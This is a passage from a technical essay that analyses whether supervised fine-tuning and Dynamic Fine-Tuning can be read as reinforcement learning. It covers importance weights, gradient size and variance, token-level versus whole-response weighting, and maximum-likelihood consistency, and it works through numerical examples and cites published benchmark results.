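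How much SFT leaves out depends on q. Suppose q is the distribution of answers that competent people would write, and each of those answers earns a reward of 1. If writers choose evenly among a thousand equally good phrasings, each phrasing has q = 0.001, so the correct weight, π/q, is 1,000π, not π. If the model already matches these writers, this ratio is 1 for every response and SFT leaves out nothing. We can't tell from a single demonstration per prompt whether its author had one acceptable answer in mind or a thousand.

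The omission does more harm when the data contain answers of different quality. Suppose two-thirds of the answers are A, with a reward of 1, and one-third are B, with a reward of 0.5. Weighting the SFT loss by reward, as in the objective that *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* describes, trains the model to give each answer in proportion to its frequency times its reward. The model converges to 80% A and 20% B, for an expected reward of 0.9, while always answering A would earn 1.

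Cao and colleagues prove a general result of this kind for policy gradients on data from another policy. For the best policy to be a stationary point, meaning that the expected update does not change it, the weights at that policy must be proportional to the importance ratio of the whole response. This holds without a KL penalty, and at least for responses whose reward differs from the baseline. The unweighted update in the example with A and B does not meet this condition, since it would move a model that always gives A back towards the mixture. SFT with one demonstration per prompt meets it because the best policy under the exact-match reward always gives y*, as the data do, so the ratio at that policy is 1.

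Five years before DFT, Pang and He's *Text Generation by Learning from Demonstrations* (2020) introduced GOLD, a training method built on the missing weight. GOLD treats text generation as reinforcement learning from a fixed set of demonstrations. Pang and He objected that maximum likelihood makes a model cover everything people write, even though this also gives probability to poor text. They wanted a model whose own outputs were consistently good, even if it missed some of the variety in human writing.

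Their derivation starts from the off-policy gradient, which weights each token by the product of all the probability ratios up to that point. They found this product sensitive to training settings and slow to converge, so they kept only the current token's ratio, accepting the resulting bias in exchange for less noise.

The ratio also needs the probability that the demonstrators gave to each response, which nobody knows. Pang and He assumed that each of the N demonstrations in the dataset had probability 1/N and that everything else had probability zero. The denominator is then a constant that they could drop, leaving

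Σ π(aₜ) · ∇log π(aₜ) · Q(aₜ),

where π(aₜ) is the probability of the demonstrated token given the text before it, and Q(aₜ) is the total reward from that token onwards. The simplest of their three rewards gives 1 at the end of any demonstrated response and 0 for all other text. Without discounting of later rewards, Q is 1 at every demonstrated token, and the formula is identical to DFT's token-level gradient.

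In practice, GOLD safeguards training by starting from a model that has finished maximum-likelihood training and taking the weights from a periodically updated copy of the model. Pang and He also tried minimum weights of up to 0.2 so that unlikely tokens could keep some influence.

Pang and He compared this simplest version, which uses a constant reward, with maximum likelihood on two tasks, using models without large-scale pretraining. On question generation, it raised BLEU, a measure of overlap with a reference text, from 14.23 to 14.96. On news summarisation, it raised ROUGE-2, a similar measure, only from 17.10 to 17.16. A version whose reward was an estimate of how likely a person would be to write each token reached 16.10 BLEU and 17.81 ROUGE-2. Most of the improvement therefore came with the estimated reward, and Pang and He dropped the constant reward from their later experiments.

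All versions gave less probability to unseen human text. Perplexity, the inverse of the typical probability per token, rose from 29 to 111 on question generation with the constant reward, and from 20 to 133 on summarisation. Pang and He expected this kind of trade-off. The version with estimated rewards was much less sensitive to the sampling method. When they sampled each token from the 20 most likely candidates, this version scored 15.38 BLEU on question generation, against 10.08 for maximum likelihood.

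Wu and colleagues cite GOLD and say it differs from their work in relying on an unknown demonstration distribution and making "a restrictive 1/N assumption". The contrast is weaker than it sounds. With one demonstration per prompt, the 1/N assumption amounts to choosing a prompt uniformly and giving its demonstrated response a probability of 1. Wu and colleagues also give that response a probability of 1, by modelling the expert as a distribution concentrated on y*. The two assumptions differ by a constant factor, which the learning rate absorbs. Their paper's additions to GOLD are the explicit identity for SFT, a simpler recipe and tests on large language models.

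### SFT as a lower bound on expected reward

Qin and Springenberg (2025), in *Supervised Fine Tuning on Curated Data is Reinforcement Learning (and can be improved)*, relate SFT to reinforcement learning through an inequality instead of an identity. For any positive number u, u ≥ 1 + log u, with equality at u = 1. Let q be the policy that generated the data, and let r be 1 for responses that pass a quality filter and 0 for the rest. Applying the inequality to the importance ratio u = π/q gives, with every average over responses from q,

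expected reward = E[ (π/q) r ] ≥ E[ r (1 + log(π/q)) ] = E[ r log π ] + constant.

The term E[r log π] is the SFT objective on the responses that pass the filter, and the constant doesn't depend on the model. SFT on curated data therefore raises a lower bound on the expected reward. The bound requires a nonnegative reward, because multiplying by a negative number would reverse the inequality.

The lower bound is often too low to guarantee anything. With one demonstration and q = 1, it is 1 + log p. At p = 0.9 this is 0.895, close to the true expected reward of 0.9, but at p = 0.5 it is 0.307. Below about p = 0.37 the bound is negative and therefore uninformative, since an expected exact-match reward can't be negative. For a 200-token response whose tokens each have probability 0.9, the bound is about −20. The bound shows that SFT pushes towards a sensible goal, but for long responses it gives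 no useful estimate of how close the model is to that goal.

We can tighten the bound by choosing a different point of contact. Setting u = p/p₀, where p₀ is the model's current probability of y*, gives

p ≥ p₀ (1 + log(p/p₀)).

The inequality p ≥ p₀(1 + log p − log p₀) holds with equality at p = p₀, where the gradient of the right-hand side is p₀ ∇log p, the whole-response DFT update. Dividing by p₀ and rearranging gives log p ≤ log p₀ + p/p₀ − 1, which bounds log p by its tangent line at p₀. Up to additive constants, the objective with the frozen inverse-probability reward is therefore an upper bound on the SFT objective, and a weighted SFT objective is a lower bound on the expected reward.

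Qin and Springenberg use this freedom to propose an importance-weighted form of SFT. They weight each response by the ratio of its probability under a chosen distribution to its probability q under the policy that generated the data. The closer the chosen distribution is to the current model, the tighter the bound. If there is a single demonstration, q = 1, and the chosen distribution is the frozen current model, then the weight is p₀ and the method is the same as whole-response DFT. With other data, the method requires an estimate of q, which DFT avoids by assuming that the demonstrated response was certain.

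Qin and Springenberg's inequality compares two objectives that both stay fixed while the model trains, so a high enough value of one guarantees a high value of the other. Wu and colleagues claim to add a precise equivalence of gradients to this work. An equivalence is stronger than an inequality, but this one supports no such guarantee, because its reward changes after every update.

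## Whether the weight makes gradients large or noisy

Even if the inverse-probability term is not a reward in the usual sense, it could still point to a fault in the updates, because 1/p grows without limit as p falls. In the first version of their paper, from August 2025, Wu and colleagues attribute "unbounded variance" to the weight and call SFT "precisely" an on-policy gradient. In the third version, from February 2026, they argue mainly that the gradient becomes too large, and training unstable, when the model gives the demonstration a low probability. They also describe the reinforcement-learning reading in this version as only a "theoretical lens".

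The claims that the weight makes gradients large and that it makes them noisy need separate tests, because a gradient can be large with no variance or small on average with high variance.

### The size of the gradient on the logits

By the softmax derivative, the gradient of a single token's log p on the logits has an entry of 1 − p for the demonstrated token. The other entries are negative and their sizes add up to 1 − p, so their squares add up to at most (1 − p)². The length of the whole vector therefore satisfies

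1 − p ≤ ‖∇log p‖ ≤ √2 (1 − p).

For a single target token with probability p, the gradient of the cross-entropy loss with respect to the logits never exceeds √2 (about 1.41) in length, however small p is. In the three-token example, where p = 0.01, its length is 1.34. If p falls to 0.0001 and the other two tokens keep their relative proportions, the inverse probability grows 100-fold, but the length rises only to 1.35.

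The bound holds because ∇log p = ∇p/p, and the softmax gives ∇p a factor of p that cancels the 1/p. For example, if p falls from 0.5 to 0.01 in a vocabulary of two tokens, 1/p grows 50-fold while the length of ∇p shrinks about 25-fold, so the length of the gradient of log p roughly doubles, from 0.71 to 1.40. In their appendix, Wu and colleagues split the cross-entropy gradient into 1/p and ∇p, and conclude that SFT amplifies updates for unlikely targets by 1/p while DFT applies a uniform factor of 1. That would be a fair comparison if ∇p had roughly the same length for every token.

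*Rethinking Token Reweighting for SFT* (September 2026) also concludes from the cancellation in the rewritten formula that the factor 1/π does not make the cross-entropy gradient with respect to the logits unbounded.

A single step on the logits also changes an unlikely token's probability very little. In the three-token example, adding 0.1 times the gradient to the logits raises p from 0.01 to 0.012, or from 0.0001 to 0.00012 if it starts there. The probability grows by about a fifth both times, although the inverse-probability weight is 100 in the first case and 10,000 in the second.

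### From logits to parameters

By the chain rule, the parameter gradient is the logit gradient multiplied by the network's Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives of every logit with respect to every parameter. This matrix can make the parameter gradient large.

The last layer multiplies an internal vector h by a weight matrix to produce the logits, and the gradient on that matrix has length ‖h‖ × ‖∇log p‖. If h has length 50, the gradient in the three-token example has length 67, which is large. But the length would be 68 at p = 0.0001, so almost all of it comes from h.

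*ProFit* (2026), which proposes leaving low-probability tokens out of the SFT loss, proves that the norm of a token's parameter gradient is at least γ(1 − p), where p is the token's probability and γ is a positive lower bound on the Jacobian's smallest singular value (the least it can stretch a logit gradient). It concludes that less likely tokens inevitably produce larger parameter gradients. The theorem doesn't establish that, because the Jacobian varies with the token and its context. If the Jacobian stretches the logit gradient three times as much for a token at p = 0.5 as for one at p = 0.01, the likelier token can have the larger parameter gradient.

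The theorem also assumes that a change in the parameters can move the logits in any direction. This holds when the output matrix is trainable and h is not zero, but not when developers freeze that matrix and train only earlier layers, as they often do to save memory. The logits can then move in no more independent directions than h has entries, typically a few thousand, while the vocabulary may have 100,000 tokens or more. Even when the assumption holds, the bound grows with 1 − p, which never exceeds 1, so it does not support growth like 1/p.

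The other source of large gradients is the number of tokens. A response's gradient is the sum of its tokens' gradients, and if these point in similar directions, the sum grows in proportion to the number of tokens. The earlier response of 200 tokens, each with probability 0.9, has an inverse probability of about 1.4 billion, but each token's logit gradient has length at most 0.14, so the 200 lengths add up to at most 28. If the software averages the loss over tokens instead of summing it, the gradient no longer grows with the number of tokens.

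Because tokens share parameters, an update for one token also changes the predictions at other positions. *Rethinking Token Reweighting for SFT* writes the first-order change in the logits at one position as a sum of contributions from every token in the batch, each multiplied by a matrix that can change its signs. SFT can therefore lower a demonstrated token's logit at one position while raising those at others. This interference can disturb training, but it depends on how the network shares parameters between contexts and can occur even when no token has a very small probability.

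The optimiser makes step size depend less on gradient size. Wu and colleagues train with AdamW, which divides each parameter's step by a running estimate of its recent gradient size, so multiplying every gradient by 100 throughout training would leave the steps almost unchanged. A sudden jump in gradient size can still cause trouble, as can an uneven division of the gradient between tokens, but a large 1/p doesn't imply either.

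### The variance of an estimator that SFT does not use

The variance charge is correct for the estimator that the rewritten formula suggests. Suppose we really did sample responses from the model and multiply each one's score by the inverse-probability reward. Write s for the score of the demonstrated response. A draw contributes s/p with probability p, and zero otherwise, so its mean is s and its mean squared length is p × ‖s‖²/p² = ‖s‖²/p. Subtracting the squared length of the mean gives

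variance = (1/p − 1) ‖s‖².

In the three-token example with p = 0.01, the variance of a single-draw gradient estimate, summed over the three logits, is 99 × 1.80, or about 178. It exceeds 18,000 at p = 0.0001 and grows without limit as p approaches zero. At p = 0.01, we would need 9,900 draws to reduce the standard error to a tenth of the gradient's length.

SFT makes none of these draws. It computes s exactly from a prompt and its demonstration, so the variance given that pair is zero. Sparsity doesn't waste examples either, because SFT uses the demonstration in every one.

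Removing the weight would not help much even if we did sample. Without the factor 1/p, a draw contributes s with probability p, so the mean is ps and the variance is p(1 − p)‖s‖². In the three-token example, the variance falls from 178 to 0.018, but the mean also shrinks 100-fold. The ratio of the standard deviation to the length of the mean is √(1/p − 1), or about 10, with or without the weight. On a single prompt, then, the weight changes the scale of the estimate but not its relative precision. With several prompts, removing the weight does reduce the noise of the total, because the prompts for which sampling works worst then count for less.

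SFT has its own noise, which comes from the choice of minibatch, the small set of examples used for one update. If we choose the examples at random, their average gradient is an unbiased estimate of the gradient over the whole dataset. Wu and colleagues call the SFT gradient a biased estimator, which is true only when it is used to estimate a different quantity, the gradient of expected exact-match reward.

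Unlikely tokens can cause most of this minibatch noise. Suppose a prefix that occurs many times in the data is followed by token A 99% of the time and token B 1% of the time, and the model has learned these probabilities exactly. Each occurrence of A gives a logit gradient of (+0.01, −0.01), and each occurrence of B gives (−0.99, +0.99). The average is zero because the model matches the data. The variance for one randomly chosen example is 0.0198, and B accounts for 99% of it.

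But the total variance falls as B becomes rarer. For a model that matches the data, it is 2p(1 − p), where p is B's probability, so at p = 0.0001 it is only 0.0002. The sampled estimator's variance, by contrast, grows without limit as B becomes rarer. If the data contain B much more often than the model predicts, the total variance can be larger, but the bound on each token's logit gradient still limits it.

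DFT reduces the minibatch noise in this example about 2,500-fold because it shrinks B's gradient to the same length as A's. But DFT's average update is no longer zero, and it pushes the model towards A even though the model already matches the data.

### Which tokens get the largest updates

The criticism is partly right about relative sizes. SFT raises the demonstrated token's logit in proportion to 1 − p, while token-level DFT raises it in proportion to p(1 − p). The table compares both with the inverse probability, 1/p.

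| Token's probability p | Inverse probability 1/p | SFT pull, 1 − p | DFT pull, p(1 − p) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 10,000 | 0.9999 | 0.0001 |
| 0.01 | 100 | 0.99 | 0.0099 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 0.9 | 0.09 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 0.9 | 1.11 | 0.1 | 0.09 |
| 0.99 | 1.01 | 0.01 | 0.0099 |

Under SFT, a token at p = 0.01 gets 99 times the pull of one at p = 0.99. Under DFT, the two get equal pulls, and tokens at p = 0.5 get the largest. The inverse probabilities of the two tokens also differ by a factor of 99, but only because the two probabilities add up to 1. From p = 0.01 to p = 0.0001, the inverse probability grows 100-fold, while the SFT pull grows by 1%.

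The imbalance comes mostly from the weak pull on tokens the model already predicts well. Suppose a response has 90 tokens at p = 0.99 and 10 tokens at p = 0.1. If we add up the pulls and ignore their directions, the likely tokens contribute 0.9 and the unlikely ones 9, so a tenth of the tokens accounts for 91% of the total. Under DFT, the two groups contribute about equally. Whether SFT's allocation is a fault depends on what the unlikely tokens are, since they may be new information, arbitrary choices of wording or errors.

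The closest measurements come from related training methods. *Do Not Let Low-Probability Tokens Over-Dominate in RL for LLMs* (2025) found that in reinforcement learning, the norm of a single token's gradient over all of a model's parameters is roughly proportional to 1 − π. The paper also proves that a single token's gradient with respect to each layer's activations is bounded. Each update in its training runs averages gradients over hundreds of thousands of tokens. The paper warns that unlikely tokens tend to dominate this average at the expense of likely ones, whose gradients it describes as equally important.

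This result should largely carry over to SFT, where every demonstrated token in effect has an advantage of 1, but the mix of tokens is different. When the model samples its own responses, a token with probability 0.01 turns up about once in a hundred opportunities. Demonstrations written by someone else can contain such tokens far more often, so unlikely tokens could make up an even larger share of the total in SFT.

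*ConfPO* (2025) reports a similar pattern in preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected responses. The gradient norm of a token's log-probability falls as the model's confidence in the token rises. To explain this, the paper writes the norm as ‖∇π‖/π, where π is the token's probability, and compares the contributions of the numerator and denominator using Shapley values, which divide an outcome among its causes. On Mistral 7B and Llama 8B, the denominator contributes more.

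The numerator also contains a factor of π, which mostly cancels the denominator, so this is not evidence that the gradient grows like 1/π. The denominator can change more than the numerator while the gradient stays within narrow limits. In the two-token example, the denominator changed 50-fold and the numerator 25-fold.

Wu and colleagues compared the probabilities of training tokens before and after fine-tuning, which gives indirect evidence from SFT itself. SFT mainly raised the probabilities of the least likely tokens, while the group with the highest probabilities barely grew. DFT raised some tokens and lowered others, leaving more of them at both extremes. Both patterns fit the table, but a change in probability over a whole training run also reflects interference between tokens and does not measure gradient size.

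*Supervised Fine-Tuning Needs to Unlock the Potential of Token Priority* (2026) makes the opposite argument, that easy tokens dominate SFT because common words and syntax are far more frequent than the tokens that carry the reasoning. It calls the result "gradient starvation" and writes it as an inequality in which the expected gradient norm of an easy token far exceeds that of a hard one.

If "easy" means "already likely", this inequality conflicts with the factor 1 − p, unless the Jacobians differ enough to reverse the factor's effect. Token frequency doesn't resolve the conflict, because the inequality compares averages per token. A weaker claim about totals could be true, since tokens at p = 0.99 would match the total contribution of tokens at p = 0.1 if there were 90 times as many of them. Common tokens could also dominate early in training, before the model has learned to predict them,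 but a pretrained model already predicts most of them well.

### The "gradient explosion" in GFT

*GFT* makes the strongest claim about gradient size, arguing that 1/π triggers "gradient explosion" when the model trains on valid but unfamiliar expert tokens, and that this drives the model towards memorisation. The bound rules out such an explosion in the gradient with respect to a single token's logits. The paper's evidence is an ablation, in which the researchers remove one component of their method at a time and compare the results.

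The paper compares training Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B with and without the multiplier that weakens updates for tokens below a probability threshold, tracking accuracy on a set of mathematics problems during training. Without the multiplier, accuracy fluctuated severely. The paper attributes this to exploding gradients, but accuracy can fluctuate for many reasons, and the comparison does not isolate the size of the gradient.

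The volatile variant also differed from SFT because it kept GFT's group scoring, which gives a negative advantage to responses that score below the group's average. If seven of the eight responses in a group earn a reward of 1 and one earns 0, the failed response has an advantage of about −2.6, and training pushes down each of its tokens' logits with a gradient of magnitude 2.6 × (1 − p).

A negative advantage creates a problem that SFT doesn't have. In SFT, the pull on a token fades as training succeeds, because p approaches 1. When training pushes a token down, p approaches 0, where 1 − p is largest, so the push stays at nearly full strength. Multiplying by p makes this push fade too. GFT's multiplier could therefore stabilise training with negative advantages without correcting a flaw in SFT. In the ablation, the volatile variant also finished ahead of plain SFT on all three benchmarks,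 which is hard to reconcile with the idea that the instability explains SFT's weaker results.

The paper compares its multiplier to gradient clipping, which limits an oversized gradient to a maximum length. Unlike clipping, the multiplier can make a large gradient smaller than one that started out smaller. With a threshold of 0.7, GFT reduces the pull of a demonstrated token at p = 0.01 from 0.99 to 0.0099, while a token at p = 0.71 keeps its full pull of 0.29. The first token's update is then about 30 times smaller than the second's, whereas clipping would have left it at least as large.

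The GFT paper also measures how far each trained model moves from the base model, using the average KL divergence on the training data. SFT moves the model furthest, while GFT keeps it about as close to the base model as a reinforcement-learning baseline does. The paper attributes this partly to the multiplier, which it says suppresses explosions from tokens with probabilities near zero. But half of the responses in each GFT group are the model's own samples, and training on text that already has high probability under the model should move it less, even without the multiplier.

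The choice of threshold also counts against an explanation based on extreme weights. A threshold of 0.01 would be enough to catch every token with an inverse probability above 100, and a threshold of 0.1 every token above 10. In GFT's experiments, the best threshold was about 0.7, at which the multiplier also reduces the updates for tokens with an inverse probability as low as 1.43. These include many tokens that the model already gives a probability above 0.5.

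## From whole responses to single tokens

The derivation treats a whole response as a single choice, but Wu and colleagues train with a loss that weights each token separately. Write pₜ for the model's probability of the t-th demonstrated token, given the prompt and the demonstrated tokens before it. Their loss for one response is

L(θ) = −Σ sg(pₜ) log pₜ, with t running from 1 to n.

The paper justifies the switch from whole responses to single tokens by citing numerical stability and the precedent of PPO (proximal policy optimisation), a widely used reinforcement-learning algorithm that also weights single tokens. The switch changes what the method maximises.

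### A sum in place of a product

The probability of the whole response is the product P = p₁p₂…pₙ, and whole-response DFT follows its gradient. In the token-level loss, each frozen factor cancels the 1/pₜ from its own logarithm, so a training step follows

Σ ∇pₜ = ∇(p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ).

This sum is the expected number of matches when the model samples one token at each position of the demonstration, always given the demonstrated text up to that position instead of its own earlier samples. For 200 tokens with a probability of 0.9 each, the sum is 180. A model writing on its own with the same probabilities would match an average of only nine tokens before departing from the demonstration.

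The sum and the product of the token probabilities can rank models differently. Suppose one model gives the two tokens of a response probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and another gives each 0.45. The first has the higher sum, 1.0 against 0.9, but the second is more than twice as likely to produce the response, with a probability of 0.20 against 0.09.

They can also have different optima. Suppose 40% of the demonstrations for a prompt read "A C", 35% read "B D" and 25% read "B E". A model that always writes "A C" has the highest expected exact-match reward, 0.40. But the sum is highest for a model that always writes "B D", because B is the more common first token and D is the more common token after B. That model's expected exact-match reward is 0.35. *Self-Privileged Fine-Tuning* (2026) proves that token-level DFT ends up putting all its probability on the most frequent next token in the data,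 which in this example leads to "B D".

The two versions also weight tokens differently within a single response. Whole-response DFT follows the gradient of the product, P Σ ∇log pₜ, which multiplies every token's score by the same factor P and so keeps the direction of the SFT update. Token-level DFT follows Σ pₜ ∇log pₜ, which gives a token with probability 0.9 nine times the weight of a token with probability 0.1.

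### The scale of the whole-response weight

If a response has 200 tokens, each with probability 0.9, P is about 7 × 10⁻¹⁰, so whole-response DFT multiplies the SFT gradient by less than a billionth. AdamW normally compensates when all gradients shrink together, because it divides each gradient by a running estimate of its size. But it adds a small constant, usually 10⁻⁸, to that estimate. Gradients this small fall below the constant, and the model nearly stops learning.

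A much higher learning rate would not solve the problem, because the weights differ so much between responses. A 100-token response with the same probability per token has about 38,000 times the weight of the 200-token one. Raising the probability per token from 0.9 to 0.95 in the 200-token response multiplies its weight by about 50,000. A few short or predictable responses would therefore account for almost all of a batch's update.

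The size of the problem depends partly on the assumption that the demonstrator would always write y*. In the GOLD derivation, the proper importance weight is the model's probability divided by the demonstrator's. If the demonstrations came from a model that gave each of the 200 tokens a probability of 0.92, the weight would be (0.9/0.92)²⁰⁰, or about 0.012, which is still small but 17 million times larger than P.

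### The prefixes still come from the data

The identity also holds for one token at a time. Let cₜ be the prompt followed by the demonstrated tokens before position t, and let aₜ be the demonstrated token there. Then

∇log pₜ = E[ (1[a = aₜ] / π(a|cₜ)) ∇log π(a|cₜ) ], with a sampled from π(·|cₜ).

Multiplying by sg(pₜ), as DFT does, removes the inverse probability and leaves a reward of 1 for matching the next token. DFT's gradient at each position is therefore exactly the on-policy gradient for a one-token task. *Aligning LLMs with Biomedical Knowledge using Balanced Fine-Tuning* (2025) derives the policy-gradient form for single tokens because DFT is defined token by token.

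The prefix cₜ still comes from the dataset, so the states are off-policy even though the average over next tokens is on-policy. *Trust Region Masking for Long-Horizon LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2025) writes the probability that a policy reaches a given prefix as the product of the probabilities of its tokens. In the 200-token example, the model would reach the demonstrated prefix before the 101st token only about 27 times in a million attempts, but token-level DFT trains on that position as if the model always reached it.

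The whole-response weight accounts for this. From the position of any one token, P splits into three factors:

P = (probability of the prefix) × pₜ × (probability of the remaining tokens).

For the 101st token, these factors are about 2.7 × 10⁻⁵, 0.9 and 3.0 × 10⁻⁵. The first is the probability that the model reaches this point, and the last is the probability that it then finishes the demonstration and receives the reward. DFT keeps only the middle factor, pₜ.

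Dropping the first factor makes training practical, since otherwise the model would learn almost nothing from the later parts of a long demonstration. But DFT, like SFT, does not train the model to continue from its own errors. Training on the model's own prefixes would require a reward for responses that differ from y*, which a dataset of demonstrations doesn't provide.

*One-Token Rollout* (2025) samples candidate tokens from the current model at each position of the original sequence and treats each one as a complete one-token trajectory. With a reward of 1 for matching the demonstrated token and 0 otherwise, the average over these samples would be the DFT gradient, which DFT computes without sampling. In both methods, the next position still starts from the demonstrated text.

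### The comparison with PPO

PPO samples responses from a recent copy of the model, the old policy, and reuses them for several updates. It multiplies each token's advantage by the ratio of the token's new probability to its old one, and uses clipping to remove the benefit of moving the ratio far from 1. PPO also has a prefix problem. As *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation* (2026) points out, these ratios correct the choice of token at each visited state, but the states still follow the old policy.

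In PPO the problem is usually small because the two policies are close. Zheng, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Stabilizing Reinforcement Learning with LLMs*, make the argument precise for rewards on whole responses, though they set aside PPO's learned estimates of each token's value. They write each token's ratio as 1 + δₜ, with δₜ small, and drop the products of these small terms:

(1 + δ₁)(1 + δ₂)…(1 + δₙ) ≈ 1 + Σ δₜ.

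If every δₜ is 0.0001 over 200 tokens, the product is 1.0202 and the approximation gives 1.02. If every δₜ is 0.01, the product is 7.3 and the approximation gives 3, so even a 1% change per token makes the approximation inaccurate when all the changes have the same sign.

The form of DFT does match PPO's. Take the old policy to be a demonstrator who always writes y*, so that each token's ratio is pₜ/1. With a reward of 1, no baseline and no clipping, PPO's objective becomes the sum of the pₜ. (With a baseline it would fail, because a demonstrator who always succeeds has an expected reward of 1, leaving every demonstrated token with an advantage of zero.)

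But the condition that justifies the approximation does not hold. If every pₜ is 0.9, every δₜ is −0.1, so the approximation to P is 1 − 20 = −19, but the true value is 7 × 10⁻¹⁰. *Trust Region Masking* shows that the token-level objective has the correct gradient at the policy that generated the data. For DFT, that policy gives every demonstrated token a probability of 1 and has nothing left to learn from the example. Clipping wouldn't help, because for a rewarded token it takes effect only when the ratio rises well above 1, and the ratio here is pₜ, which cannot exceed 1.

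The approximation is still a valid lower bound. The chance of at least one mismatch is at most the sum of the separate chances, so

P ≥ 1 − Σ (1 − pₜ).

Token-level DFT therefore raises a lower bound on the expected exact-match reward, but the bound is positive only when the expected number of mismatches is below one. For example, if a model has almost memorised a 200-token demonstration and gives each token probability 0.999, the bound is 0.80 and the expected reward P is 0.82.

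### Testing the whole-response weight

Wu and colleagues compared the versions by fine-tuning Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B. They also tried a geometric-mean weight, P^(1/n), taken from the reinforcement-learning method GSPO. According to *Principled RL for Diffusion LLMs Emerges from a Sequence-Level Perspective* (2025), GSPO keeps a ratio for the whole response but stabilises it by normalising for length. If each of 200 tokens has probability 0.9, the geometric mean is also 0.9. The table gives accuracy in per cent, averaged over 16 sampled answers per question.

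| Weighting | Math500 | Minerva Math | Olympiad Bench | AIME 2024 | AMC 2023 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model, before fine-tuning) | 31.66 | 8.51 | 15.88 | 4.16 | 19.38 | 15.92 |
| Whole response | 31.26 | 8.05 | 16.47 | 3.12 | 19.84 | 15.75 |
| Geometric mean | 42.87 | 12.34 | 13.03 | 1.23 | 16.56 | 17.21 |
| Single token | 64.89 | 20.94 | 27.08 | 6.87 | 38.13 | 31.58 |

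The model trained with whole-response weights scores almost the same as the base model, as we would expect if it barely trained. This result can't show whether the weight would help if it were numerically usable.

The geometric-mean result is more informative, because that model did change. Its average score is slightly below plain SFT's 18.01, and like SFT it gained on Math500 and Minerva Math but lost on the other three benchmarks. This similarity is expected, because the weight is the same for every token in a response and varies little between responses. A response with a geometric-mean token probability of 0.95 gets only 6% more weight than one with 0.9. Geometric-mean weighting is therefore close to SFT with a slightly lower learning rate.

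*Rethinking Token Reweighting for SFT* trained DFT on the same base model with three random seeds, updating only small added matrices, and the scores averaged 32.31 with a standard deviation of 0.92. The gain from token weighting is far too large to be chance variation between runs, but the 0.8-point gap between geometric-mean weighting and SFT could easily be noise.

### Where the gain comes from

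One explanation is that the derived correction is right but only its token-level approximation is numerically usable. If so, a stabilised whole-response weight should also improve on SFT. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Good SFT Optimizes for SFT, Better SFT Prepares for Reinforcement Learning*, tested such weights on correct answers generated by Qwen3-8B. Because they knew which model had generated the answers, they could divide by its probabilities instead of assuming a probability of 1. They computed the weights as logarithms and clipped them at several points.

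After a further round of reinforcement learning, their whole-response version outperformed standard SFT, as did a version that weights each token by the probability ratio of the tokens after it. Weighting each token by its own ratio worked less well. On mathematics benchmarks, models with 0.6, 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters averaged 10%, 18%, 38% and 30% with this weight, against 9%, 23%, 39% and 36% with SFT. The version based on later tokens averaged 12%, 26%, 44% and 41%. These results suggest that the factor for the remaining tokens, which DFT drops, can be useful.

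They give only limited support to the first explanation, though. Zhang and colleagues designed the weights to prepare a model for reinforcement learning and say that they may not beat SFT before that stage. Wu and colleagues measured DFT's gain before reinforcement learning. The clipping also kept each single-token ratio between about 0.92 and 1.35, a much milder reweighting than DFT's. Zhang and colleagues' method did beat DFT in a direct comparison after reinforcement learning.

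The other explanation is that DFT works because it changes the balance between tokens within a response, which the whole-response derivation never does. This explanation doesn't require an inverse-probability reward. Wu and colleagues suggest a mechanism of this kind in their appendix, where they compare DFT to methods for learning from noisy demonstrations. Their reasoning is that actions that are hard to predict are more likely to be mistakes, so training should give them less weight. They also found that the tokens with the lowest probabilities after training were mostly connecting words and punctuation, such as "the", "let" and commas.

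One method in *PriFT* (Wang, Salzmann and colleagues, 2026) weights each token by its probability under the frozen starting model instead of the model in training, so the weight no longer cancels the inverse probability. If a token starts at 0.1 and falls to 0.001 during training, its reward in the policy-gradient form is 0.1/0.001 = 100, whereas DFT would hold it at 1. This change raised pass@16, the chance that at least one of 16 sampled answers is correct, by 14.76 points on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, though it should have hurt if the cancellation were the source of the gain. The experiment shows that a method can do better without cancellation, but not that cancellation is useless, because the two weights start out equal and stay correlated.

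Other weightings that favour likely tokens also work. Li, Qiu and colleagues (2025) found in *Beyond Log Likelihood* that the losses −p and −p¹⁰, where p is now the probability of a single token, both outperform the usual −log p when the base model is already strong in the domain. When the base model was weak, −log p performed best. The −p loss has the same gradient as token-level DFT. The −p¹⁰ loss corresponds to a reward of 10p⁹ for a match, which is about 200 times larger at p = 0.9 than at p = 0.5, and the derivation gives no reason to use such a reward.

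Training on unlikely tokens sometimes helps. Wang and colleagues also fine-tuned LLaMA-2-7B on 10,000 medical exam questions, using only half of the answer tokens. Average accuracy was 35.68% with the half that was less likely under the starting model, 30.59% with the likelier half, and 33.37% with SFT on all tokens. So the second explanation fits the evidence better, but the balance between tokens that helps depends on the model and the data.

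Short responses would allow a cleaner test. Five tokens with a probability of 0.9 each have a joint probability of 0.59, so whole-response weights would cause no numerical problems. If DFT helps because it removes the inverse probability, whole-response DFT should beat SFT on such data. If it helps because it changes the balance between tokens within a response, whole-response DFT should perform about as well as SFT, and token-level DFT should beat both.

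## What maximum likelihood guarantees and what removing the weight gives up

Dropping the inverse probability also changes the distribution that training converges to. Minimising cross-entropy is maximum likelihood estimation, and a standard theorem of statistics describes what that converges to.

### Consistency

Suppose the prompt-response pairs are drawn independently from a fixed source, in which response y follows prompt x with probability q(y|x). Suppose also that some parameter setting θ₀ makes the model equal to q (the model is correctly specified) and that no other setting does (it is identifiable). Then, under some technical conditions, the parameters that maximise the likelihood of n examples converge to θ₀ as n grows. This convergence to the true value is called consistency.

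The argument has two steps. By the law of large numbers, the average log-probability of the demonstrations approaches its expected value under q. For each prompt, that expected value splits into two parts:

E[log π(y|x)] = −H(q) − KL(q ‖ π), with y sampled from q.

H(q) is the entropy of the demonstrators' responses and does not depend on the model. The KL divergence is zero when π = q and positive otherwise, so the expected log-probability is highest when the model matches the data distribution.

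Language models violate some of these conditions. Swapping two hidden units of a network, along with their connections, leaves its predictions unchanged, so the parameters are not identifiable, but the predicted distribution can still converge to q. If no parameter setting reproduces q, maximum likelihood leads to the distribution the model can represent with the smallest KL divergence from q. The tokens of a response can depend on one another without violating the conditions, because the loss conditions each token on its prefix. The theorem also assumes that training finds the maximum, which a single pass over a dataset does not ensure.

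### Proper scoring rules

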